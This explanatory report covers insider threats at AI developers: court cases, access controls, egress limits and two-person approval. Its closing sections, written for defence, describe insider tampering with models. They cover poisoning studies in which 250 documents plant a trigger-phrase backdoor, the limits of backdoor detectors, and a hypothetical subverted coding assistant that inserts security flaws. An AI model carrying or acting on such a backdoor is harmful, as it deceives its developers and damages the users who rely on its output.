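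His detention has also been disputed. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held in October as a flight risk, after prosecutors pointed to a one-way ticket to Riyadh. His lawyer replied that he had an interview for US citizenship on November 6. On November 24 the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, and remarked, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." In December prosecutors asked for his return to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, a headline that overstates the charge. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the court has set his trial for January 20, 2027. The defense plans to seek a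 delay. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

### Civil claims over departing staff

When an employee leaves for a competitor, the dispute often goes to civil court, where the company only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets on July 10, 2026. OpenAI contests the suit and has made very similar accusations against Apple. In October it told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. On November 27 it filed claims against Apple and two former employees, as WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026) reports. One of the two had joined OpenAI from Apple, stayed six months and returned to Apple in June. OpenAI alleges that he sent dozens of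 documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers and, at Apple's request, presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives in July.

OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressing suppliers to disclose their work for OpenAI and to identify the employees assigned to it. Those supplier employees are insiders under CISA's definition because they know about OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI doesn't employ them and can't easily watch for pressure on them. These are one litigant's claims about another, and the two companies won't face each other over them until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

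xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded, sued a former engineer in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files as he prepared to move to OpenAI. OpenAI, which xAI also sued, has denied any interest in other laboratories' secrets.

In each of these suits, the alleged taking involves someone moving from one employer to another. Ding made his final download at the same point, less than two weeks before he resigned.

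### Access controls and signals outside the network

The five stages of a theft, from reaching a system to staying unnoticed, make the two criminal cases easier to compare.

| Stage | Ding | Alfozan, as prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the system | Google employed him and connected him to its network | OpenAI employed him and let him into the building |
| Gain access | His job allowed him to read the designs | He had no authority to use the room, but a camera filmed him inside it |
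| Find the asset | He worked on the technology | He asked an internal AI tool about rooms, calendars and meetings |
| Take it out | He uploaded files to a personal cloud account | He recorded conversations and kept the audio on a personal laptop |
| Stay unnoticed | More than 18 months from first upload to final download | Up to about three weeks |

In Ding's case, Google's access controls worked as designed, because he was an employee with a reason to know about the data centers. The first control that could have stopped him was therefore the one on outgoing data. He sent the files to a service that Google runs. A rule that approves destinations by service name can't tell a company account from a personal one, so it has to check the account as well. It is unclear whether Google's rules did so in 2022.

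Network controls had little bearing on the alleged recordings at OpenAI, because limits on storage access and outgoing traffic protect files and the information here was spoken conversation. The relevant controls were the restriction on entering the room, a camera that had not yet been installed, and the routine check of the room. The check worked, at least for that recorder. The entry restriction seems to have been weaker, since Alfozan could enter the room on October 5, although by then OpenAI may have preferred to let him in and watch him.

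Some signs were visible on the network. Ding's uploads continued for about a year, and the questions about meeting rooms went to Codex. These signs are much easier to recognize in hindsight. Engineers at a large company ask every day where a meeting is, and someone who asks who is visiting the office could just want to meet the visitors. Alfozan also had an apparent reason to be interested in Saudi officials, because he had hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended.

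Several of the clearest signals came from elsewhere. Ding had an undisclosed post at one company, ran another, and was telling investors in writing about experience with Google's computing platform. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 read, "We just need to replicate and upgrade it." The badge record that prosecutors described shows only that a valid card opened a door, which by itself would have suggested that Ding was in the office. It becomes suspicious only when someone compares it with his travel or with camera footage of whoever was holding the card. Personnel staff, building security and the network team may each hold one of these records, and none has much reason to worry about its own.

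In another Google case, a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced their arrests in early 2026. The Stack's *FBI arrests Google sisters for alleged trade secret theft* reports that, according to prosecutors, Google's internal security systems detected the activity of one of the three. The charges have not led to convictions, but the case is still a reason not to conclude from Ding's 18 months that monitoring inside a network never works.

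The shorter time at OpenAI also does not establish a trend, because the cases differ in company, year, method and kind of information, and the OpenAI figure rests on allegations that no jury has heard.

### The public record on stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed assessment by independent experts, found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The cases that became public in 2026 give no reason to revise that finding. Ding took hardware and software designs, OpenAI has reported no sign that Alfozan accessed its weights, and the dispute between Apple and OpenAI is about products.

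The lack of a publicly confirmed theft of model weights is some evidence that they are difficult to steal, as their size would suggest. Someone who wants to help a rival may also find designs easier to take and nearly as useful. But a theft is publicly confirmed only if the developer notices that someone copied the files, is confident enough to confirm it, and then either discloses it or someone else does. A state that obtained a leading model's weights would also have strong reason to keep its use of them secret.

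A small calculation shows how little the absence of public cases can establish. Suppose that each theft of weights has a 20 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If three thefts had taken place, the chance that none of them became public would be

(1 − 0.2)^3 ≈ 0.51,

or about even. With ten thefts it would fall to about 11 percent. So on these invented numbers, a clean public record would be fairly strong evidence against ten hidden thefts and almost no evidence against one or two. The result depends heavily on the 20 percent, which nobody has measured. If developers would detect and disclose nearly every theft, the clean record would be very reassuring.

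### Why the known cases are a biased sample

An insider case becomes public only after several people have made decisions about it. Someone at the company must notice the conduct and recognize it as wrongdoing. Managers must then decide whether to call the police, sue, or dismiss the employee quietly, knowing that a court case may embarrass the company and expose details of the secrets it wants to protect. Prosecutors must decide they can prove a crime. Each decision keeps some kinds of cases from the public more than others.

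Suppose that 20 insiders copy files and another 20 carry ideas away in their heads. Employers detect half of those who copy files and 5 percent of the others. Prosecutors charge 40 percent of the detected file copiers and 10 percent of the others, because a conversation is harder to prove than an upload. The expected numbers of prosecutions are

20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4 for copied files, and

20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 for remembered ideas.

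File copying would then account for half of the thefts and about 98 percent of the prosecutions. These figures are made up, but prosecutions probably do overrepresent file copying. This matters for a developer with algorithmic insights to protect, because a program based only on prosecuted cases would devote nearly all its resources to files.

The known cases also probably overrepresent people who left evidence behind. Ding put his plans in writing for investors. Investigators in the OpenAI case say they found a recorder in the same bag as Alfozan's wallet. OpenAI found a suspect quickly in October, but that offers little reassurance about an insider trained and helped by a capable intelligence service. None of these cases involves someone who got the job under a false identity, which is a separate problem for hiring.

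Detection also depends on the employer. A company that keeps good logs and is willing to go to the police will produce more public cases than a careless company with the same number of thefts. Google appears in two of the criminal cases here, which may partly reflect its size and its ability to detect theft. A count of known cases is therefore a poor way to rank companies by security.

Counting dismissals wouldn't correct the sample, since employers dismiss people over sensitive information for very different reasons. CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device* mentions that in the week of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI also announced it had fired three safety researchers over its rules on handling such information. Those firings involved a policy dispute rather than theft.

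Prosecutors' priorities also shape the sample. Ding's case went through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a US government group that works to stop the transfer of advanced technology to foreign adversaries, and the Justice Department had said that AI would be its top priority. An employee who takes the same files to a domestic competitor is more likely to face legal action from the employer than an FBI investigation. This selection would make foreign-born staff overrepresented in the criminal cases even if they were no more likely than anyone else to steal, so the cases don't show that they are the main source of risk.

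Foreign governments recruit employees of technology companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. But the evidence of foreign recruitment in the two AI cases is weaker than the headlines suggest. A judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions for lack of proof that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, and prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with interception.

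## Restricting access and outbound transfers

Linwei Ding's job gave him access to Google's designs, and his uploads continued for about a year. Some preventive controls reduce what one employee can access, and others restrict what can leave the company. None of them requires a security team to guess who means harm. However, they slow researchers down, so a company needs to know what each one protects and how it can fail.

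### Fewer people, for less time

For model weights, least privilege mostly means limiting how many people have access. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The benchmark gives no outside service access to the weights.

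A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each person on the list has a 0.1 percent chance of compromise, which here means turning to theft, giving in to pressure or losing control of an account. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people is compromised is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

With 50 people it falls to

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percent.

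The 0.1 percent is invented, and it is far more optimistic than the 2 percent in Nevo's illustration.

The list also has to include everyone who has access in practice, such as administrators who can add names to it and engineers who can change the code that protects the weights. RAND therefore counts changes to security-relevant code and settings as sensitive interactions, along with direct access to the weights. If 50 people can read the weights and another 150 can alter the system that restricts access, the calculation should use 200, which gives about 18 percent.

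RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how short the list of people with access to model weights should be. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the list is cut to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The effect of a cut depends heavily on what people removed from the list can still do, and a good restricted interface may let most of them continue their work.

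A company can also limit how long each permission lasts. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody has persistent access, so people must renew their permissions periodically. Suppose 200 researchers each need the weights for two weeks a year. If their permissions expire after those two weeks, only about eight researchers have access in an average week (200 × 2/52 ≈ 7.7), and an attacker who steals one of their accounts at random can use it to reach the weights about 4 percent of the time, rather than on any day of the year as with permanent permissions.

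Expiring permissions are much less effective against a malicious researcher, who can wait until she is granted her own two weeks of access. Permissions can also lapse in the middle of an experiment, which tempts people to ask for more time than they need. If managers then renew every request automatically, employees effectively have permanent access again, with added paperwork.

Permissions also accumulate as people change projects. OpenAI now uses AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. This seems a good use for them, since people tend to postpone the tedious work of checking thousands of permissions, but someone still has to know which ones a researcher needs.

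### Separate projects

Developers can apply least privilege to knowledge by separating projects. OpenAI has used "information tenting," in which only staff formally "read in" to a project can open or discuss its material. It was already doing this while developing its o1 model in 2024, and it tightened security further after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which is based on Financial Times coverage, reports that the same restrictions apply to senior staff and that sensitive projects are moving to isolated, offline environments. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security, and it denied that any specific breach had prompted the changes.

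Separating projects reduces the size of a loss more than the chance of one. If a company has ten projects with 30 people on each, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of the 300 is compromised is about 26 percent, whether or not the company separates the projects. But if each person can see only one project, a single thief can take a tenth of the secrets instead of all of them.

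Some people need access to several projects. A manager may supervise more than one team, and an engineer who maintains shared software may serve all of them. These people are especially attractive targets because their access isn't limited to one project. Separation also fails if teams keep their files apart but discuss them in the same chat channel, or store their code where everyone can read it.

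City AM reports that tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed collaboration. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government insider programs would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI developers. Thiergart supports strong security and co-leads a task force of about 40 people that aims to make SL5 an option for US developers within three years. Her objection is a good reason to reserve the strictest compartmentalization for a few projects whose secrets will stay valuable, and to leave ordinary research more open.

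### A second person's approval

Two-person authorization requires a second qualified person to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such system. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

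Requiring a colleague to approve access to a model stops an employee who acts alone and an outsider who has taken over a single account. It may also catch honest mistakes, because the colleague can ask why someone needs the whole model to run a small test.

Return to the 50 people who each have a 0.1 percent chance of compromise. If a theft needs two of them, the relevant figure is the chance that at least two are compromised. To find it, subtract the chance that nobody is compromised and the chance that exactly one person is:

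1 − 0.999^50 − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 percent.

The chance that at least two of the 50 people are compromised is roughly a fortieth of the 4.9 percent chance that at least one is. The benefit of requiring two people shrinks quickly if people are less trustworthy. At Nevo's figure of 2 percent per person, the chance that at least two are compromised is 26 percent.

All of these figures assume that one person's compromise has no bearing on another's. Recruitment in groups breaks that assumption. An employee who has agreed to help an outsider may bring in a friend or a spouse on the same team, and an intelligence service that has found one willing person knows whom to ask about next. Suppose that the 50 people work in ten teams of five, and that a whole team goes bad together or not at all. Each person's risk is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least two compromised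 people is now

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01, or about 1 percent.

This is about eight times the figure for independent cases. The chance of at least one bad case falls from 4.9 to 1 percent, because the bad cases now cluster. Malware can have a similar effect, since one infected program may give an attacker control of many employees' laptops at once.

Careless approvals do even more damage. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading the request adds no independent judgment, so one compromised person is enough. The chance of exactly one compromised person among the 50 is about 4.8 percent. If colleagues approve 10 percent of requests unread, the total risk for a single request becomes

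0.0012 + 0.048 × 0.10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

If approvers don't read 50 percent of the requests they approve, the figure is about 2.5 percent, and the rule has lost most of its value. Approvers are likely to skip the reading where requests are frequent and nearly always legitimate, because someone who has seen 300 good requests in a row has little reason to study the next one. Friends may also approve each other's requests as a courtesy.

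A company can assign the approver at random instead of letting the requester choose. If a thief has one accomplice among 49 possible approvers, a random choice picks the accomplice only about 2 percent of the time. The chance is higher if few people understand the work, because the pool of approvers is smaller. The company can also reduce the number of requests so that each one gets more attention.

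RAND adds that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for example through an emergency override or direct access to the underlying files. At SL4, RAND also asks for at least 24 hours between the proposal and final acceptance of any change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay gives several people time to see and block a malicious change, so an attacker who controls two employees' machines can't propose and approve one overnight.

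The main drawback of requiring approval is the delay. An approver may need only ten minutes to handle a request, but an engineer whose training run has stopped at 3 a.m. has to find an approver who is awake. A company therefore needs approvers on call, which is much cheaper than leaving thousands of chips idle and much safer than giving engineers a permanent way around the rule.

### Using weights without copying them

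Since most work with weights doesn't require a copy of the file, RAND's SL3 benchmark bars even authorized users from reading the weights directly in ordinary work. Users instead work through an interface that makes copying difficult, for which RAND offers three designs.

| Interface | What a researcher can do | What hinders copying | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Run the model and train it further through a fixed set of operations | The security team reviews every operation | A new kind of experiment may need a new review |
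| Restricted output | Run any code on a server that holds the weights | Only a small amount of data can leave the server | Large results may exceed the limit |
| Isolated network | Run any code and see all the results | No outside connections, and no storage devices in or out of the room | Researchers must come to the room, and it is expensive to expand |

The approved functions can support further training of a finished model as well as ordinary use, in which a person sends text and receives text. To train the model, a researcher can use two operations. The first sends input through the model and returns the result. The second takes the researcher's measure of how that result should change, works backward through the model, and returns the corresponding changes for the input. The researcher designs the training without ever reading the weights.

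Reviewers of these functions have to consider repeated use, because a function that returns one harmless-looking number can release the whole file if nobody limits how often it runs. RAND warns that making code resistant to abuse is much harder than checking that it doesn't copy the weights outright. The security team needs people who understand both machine learning and attacks, and such people are scarce.

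Restricted output gives researchers more freedom because the security team doesn't have to approve their code. RAND's examples include a server that can return 400 kilobytes an hour and a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per approved researcher. Under that quota, one person would need about 167 years to take a 2-terabyte model.

The per-person quota offers less protection if accounts are combined. RAND suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. Together, 50 accounts could take 50 gigabytes a month, or 2 terabytes in 40 months. Fifty researchers are very unlikely to conspire, but a flaw in the login system might give one attacker control of all 50 accounts. The company should therefore limit the total data transferred across all accounts as well as the amount each person can transfer.

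On the isolated network, researchers can use the weights freely as long as nothing electronic leaves the room. This suits the most open-ended work, but it depends on thorough searches, and RAND expects that checking people for digital devices will become harder.

These interfaces would greatly disrupt some research. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing workflows fit none of the three designs because they provide full access to the weights. These workflows include popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability researchers often work on safety, so a badly designed restriction could slow the search for dangerous behavior. The company can move these researchers to the isolated network or rebuild their tools, but both are expensive.

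A company sometimes needs another full copy of the model weights, for instance to open a new data center. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve each new copy, and that the company fix the number of copies in advance. An unrecorded copy on a less protected server would defeat all the other restrictions.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. An administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read the weights. Confidential computing prevents this with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip processes it. The processing takes place in a protected area called a trusted execution environment.

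RAND set out how this should work for a model. The protected hardware creates the encryption key for the weights and never releases it. It runs only code that the company has audited and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and sends out the answer. It can't send out anything else, including the weights and the key.

Restricting access helps an insider threat program by reducing the number of people who can read the model. Infrastructure engineers can repair a server, and a cloud provider's staff can run the building, without being able to read the model, so whole groups no longer need to be counted. In the earlier calculation, cutting the number of people with practical access from 200 to 50 lowers the chance that at least one of them is compromised from 18 to 4.9 percent.

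RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a valuable next step, though they agreed on little else at the higher security levels. But in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology for AI chips immature and possibly not ready for production. The versions then available for graphics chips did not protect against physical attacks, a serious gap if the attacker is a technician who can open the machine.

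The rule about signed code also limits where confidential computing is useful. It suits a public service that runs the same program millions of times a day, but works much less well for research, because researchers change their code constantly and each change would need an audit. If training takes place outside the protected hardware, the training cluster also needs its own defenses until the company has encrypted the finished model.

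A flaw in the approved code can undo the protection that confidential computing provides, and so can a malicious employee with authority to sign that code. Signing therefore needs its own two-person authorization. Confidential computing also doesn't stop authorized users from misusing the model's answers.

### Limits on outbound data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It takes advantage of the size of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. On a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

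16 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

At 10 megabits per second, it takes

16 × 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days.

A theft that would have taken about an hour now takes more than two weeks, which gives the security team a chance to notice it and cut the connection.

However, a thief may not need the full file. RAND advises companies to assume that someone could copy only four bits per weight and still have a model that performs well. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model handles each input, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND recommends planning as if the useful part were at least ten times smaller than the file. The table shows the effect for the same trillion-parameter model.

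| Limit | Full file (2 TB) | Four bits per weight (500 GB) | A quarter of the four-bit copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 5 percent of the full file per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | About 570 years | About 140 years | About 36 years |

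At a limit of 10 megabits per second, protection depends almost entirely on detecting the transfer. If the security team has a 10 percent chance of noticing it on any given day, the team has an 86 percent chance of noticing it during the 18.5 days needed to copy the full file. The chance falls to about 11 percent for the smallest copy, which takes 28 hours. The two lowest limits in the table offer much stronger protection because they could make theft too slow to be worthwhile even if nobody noticed it.

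Those stricter limits are also much harder to operate under. RAND suggests 5 percent of the weights per year as a possible limit at SL4, where hardware enforces it on every connection to a protected system. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes per second. At six bytes a word, the system could send out roughly 530 words per second, far too few for a chatbot with millions of users. A company could spread the work over many protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but each added system would increase the total amount of data that could leave. RAND acknowledges that choosing the right threshold needs more research.

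The experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought companies could adopt them with little disruption. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Both views may be right for different systems, since a research server that returns short summaries can tolerate a tight limit but a public service can't.

Training runs move terabytes of checkpoints between machines, so a low limit on outbound data from each machine would stop the training. If the company instead limits data leaving the entire cluster, checkpoints can move freely inside it. But an insider could avoid that limit by taking data out another way, such as through an unmonitored connection or on a removed disk.

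Anthropic began using egress limits in 2025 and described them as preliminary. It considered them more unusual and experimental than its other new measures, many of which follow established practice. Anthropic wrote that the work had already required it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, which helped with detection. It expects to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

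Anthropic did not publish the limit, so an outsider can't work out whether a theft would take hours or years. The company also said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them, and the standard it was meeting does not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was more candid about its security than most companies are, but this is its own account and describes its security as of May 2025.

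After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that one compromised job can't by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks, according to SecurityWeek. The change should also hinder an employee who runs a malicious program on a research machine.

Even a strict egress limit leaves a lot unprotected. Thiergart pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, which would pass through a 10-megabit connection in a fraction of a second. If Ding's 1,000 files had averaged 1 megabyte each, they would have taken about 13 minutes. Passwords, customer lists, release plans and some models are also small. A limit on outgoing data also does not stop someone who photographs a screen, remembers a design, or changes the model from inside the network.

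### Broad code access at OpenAI

Companies' own descriptions of their controls can make the controls seem more orderly than they are. In November 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The report relies mainly on five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

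The most specific complaint was about OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Many technology companies use monorepos so that engineers can find and reuse each other's code, but a monorepo that everyone can read conflicts with the principle of least privilege.

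The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers, but Reuters noted that AI agents can now sift through that amount of material. If OpenAI was relying on confusing code to protect its secrets, even unintentionally, that protection has been weakening as AI agents, including OpenAI's own, improve.

The sources also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of them said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the sandboxes where researchers test new models, and that employees often modified those tools but did not always test the changes for security problems.

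OpenAI disputed much of this account. It said much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, critical details of its models or the weights. One of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and its spokesperson Elana Widmann said its recent actions showed the security program "doing its job."

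The two accounts can be partly reconciled. OpenAI may have tightly restricted access to a few important projects by 2025 while leaving most of its ordinary code open to engineers, and some of the complaints describe earlier years. The remaining disagreement is about how much valuable knowledge the open code contained, which only someone who has seen the repository could settle. The reply is more reassuring about weights than about algorithmic insights, because useful techniques can be scattered through code that nobody has labeled sensitive.

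An incident from July 2026 suggests that broad access to a code repository makes it more vulnerable to outside attackers. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers had broken into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees with the help of an Anthropic model. They gained access to some internal systems, including OpenAI's monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. When many employees can read the same repository, an attacker can target whichever of them is easiest to impersonate.

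In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. Controls on model weights would not have protected the conversations Cathedral described. OpenAI has since recruited the start-up to test its own defenses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

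### The cost to research

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security." His description of their incentives is plausible, because a company notices at once when a project is late but may never learn that a rival copied its work.

These controls all burden staff, but some do so much more than others. Approvals for access to weights can take little staff time if few people need them. If 50 people each make two requests a week, and each request takes 15 minutes of staff time, approvals take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. If 1,000 people made requests at the same rate, approvals would take 500 hours a week, and the approvers would probably stop reading the requests. Keeping the list of people who need access short therefore saves staff time and makes reviews more careful.

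Restrictions on sharing ideas probably hinder work much more. Neither City AM's report of slower collaboration nor Thiergart's warning includes a measurement, but both concern separation between projects, where the loss is likely to be greatest. DePue's objection is therefore a good reason not to separate every project, but a weak reason to give people access to raw weights they don't need.

OpenAI seems to have accepted that tightening security takes some engineers away from product work. One of Reuters's sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. A company that builds restricted interfaces early may not have to divert so many people at once.

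Even a company that cares only about speed should weigh the delay these controls cause against the lead it could lose. Suppose a set of controls slows research by 5 percent, or about 18 days a year, and a successful theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The controls save as much time as they take if they reduce the annual chance of such a theft by 10 percentage points, since 10 percent of six months is also about 18 days. If the risk was only 2 percent without them, the same controls take more time than they save. Nobody has reliable figures for either the slowdown or the risk, so people can disagree about the controls in good faith. The calculation also leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, which a company racing its competitors has less reason to consider.

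## Preventing insiders from tampering with models

If an engineer tampers with a model before release, every customer receives the altered version, whereas copying a model leaves the developer's own version working as designed. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that attackers have secretly trained to add subtle security flaws to American software. The developer finds out after nine months, and companies have to rewrite years of software because nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. A real developer would face the same difficulty, because it could withdraw a bad model quickly but could not undo the work the model had already done.

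Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage does much less harm, and ordinary performance tests should reveal most of it. Subversion is the greater concern because a subverted model can still do its normal work well and pass those tests.

Limits on outbound data don't detect either kind of tampering, since nothing leaves the company. Restrictions on reading the weights don't help much either, because a researcher can change a model's weights by training it through a restricted interface, perhaps without ever seeing them. More people can therefore probably alter a model than copy it, and they may include contractors who write training examples.

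### Where a change can enter

| Point of entry | What a harmful change could do | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model unwanted behavior through manipulated examples | Records of where data came from, filters, and approval for changes |
| Training code | Alter how the model learns or which data it uses | Review by a second engineer and signed versions |
| Reward signals, the scores that tell a model which answers were better | Favor answers the developer wouldn't have chosen | Scoring rules that the training team can't change alone |
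| Evaluation results | Conceal a fault that tests had found | Independent tests and protected records |
| Stored weights | Replace the approved model with another | Signed checkpoints |
| Deployed system | Run the wrong model, or add hidden instructions to the right one | Regular comparison with the approved version |

Banerjee and Aarne consider training data the main point of entry. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, uses a lot of text from the public web, so an outsider can try to add poisoned text but can't be sure it will get through the developer's filters. Post-training, which turns the pre-trained model into a useful assistant, relies mostly on private data. An attacker usually needs an insider's access to change that data, and an insider may also know how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne give no figures, but they think developers probably vet post-training data less carefully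 than pre-training data.

Crude changes to the weights are less of a concern because developers routinely record a model's error rate at each checkpoint, and random damage would make that rate jump suddenly. Replacing the whole model with one trained elsewhere is more serious, because the replacement might perform normally in tests.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. This is the closest thing to a public case, but little is public about the incident, and the allegation describes sabotage rather than a backdoor.

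### How little data a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

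The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. When the team gave finished models further training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

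These results make insiders more worrying, because one person could write or approve a few hundred documents during ordinary work. But producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behavior, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, needs more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training, though further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor in one of their experiments. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

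Filters make an outsider's task harder. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker must plant about

250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000

documents for 250 to get through. That is still a tiny amount of text for a frontier model. An insider who can add data after the filter has run gets no such obstacle, so a developer should lock each dataset once it has passed the filter and require approval for any later change.

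### How hard backdoors are to find

TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, was the largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. Competing teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on clean and backdoored models the teams had not seen.

The two best-performing methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion, which works backward from a model's behavior to reconstruct the input that sets off the backdoor, held up better on larger models but takes far more computing power. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs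 to search.

High scores in the competition could also be misleading. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. When testers tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the weakest of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with a different task, making backdoors less reliable made little difference to detection. The 12 models are a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker with many chances to use a backdoor doesn't need it to work every time.

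Detectors also had trouble with clean models. Some clean models learn false shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can flag these as deliberate backdoors. An alarm therefore doesn't establish that anyone tampered with the model. The program also found no way to be certain that a backdoor had been completely removed.

The testers got a more encouraging result with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They trained the probes to recognize when a backdoor was active, and the median score was 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the training examples contained the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

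TrojAI did not cover language models above seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, and it did little work on finding poisoned data before training. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how well a developer with full access to its own training records could protect a frontier model, but better evidence that a developer shouldn't rely on inspecting the finished model to detect tampering.

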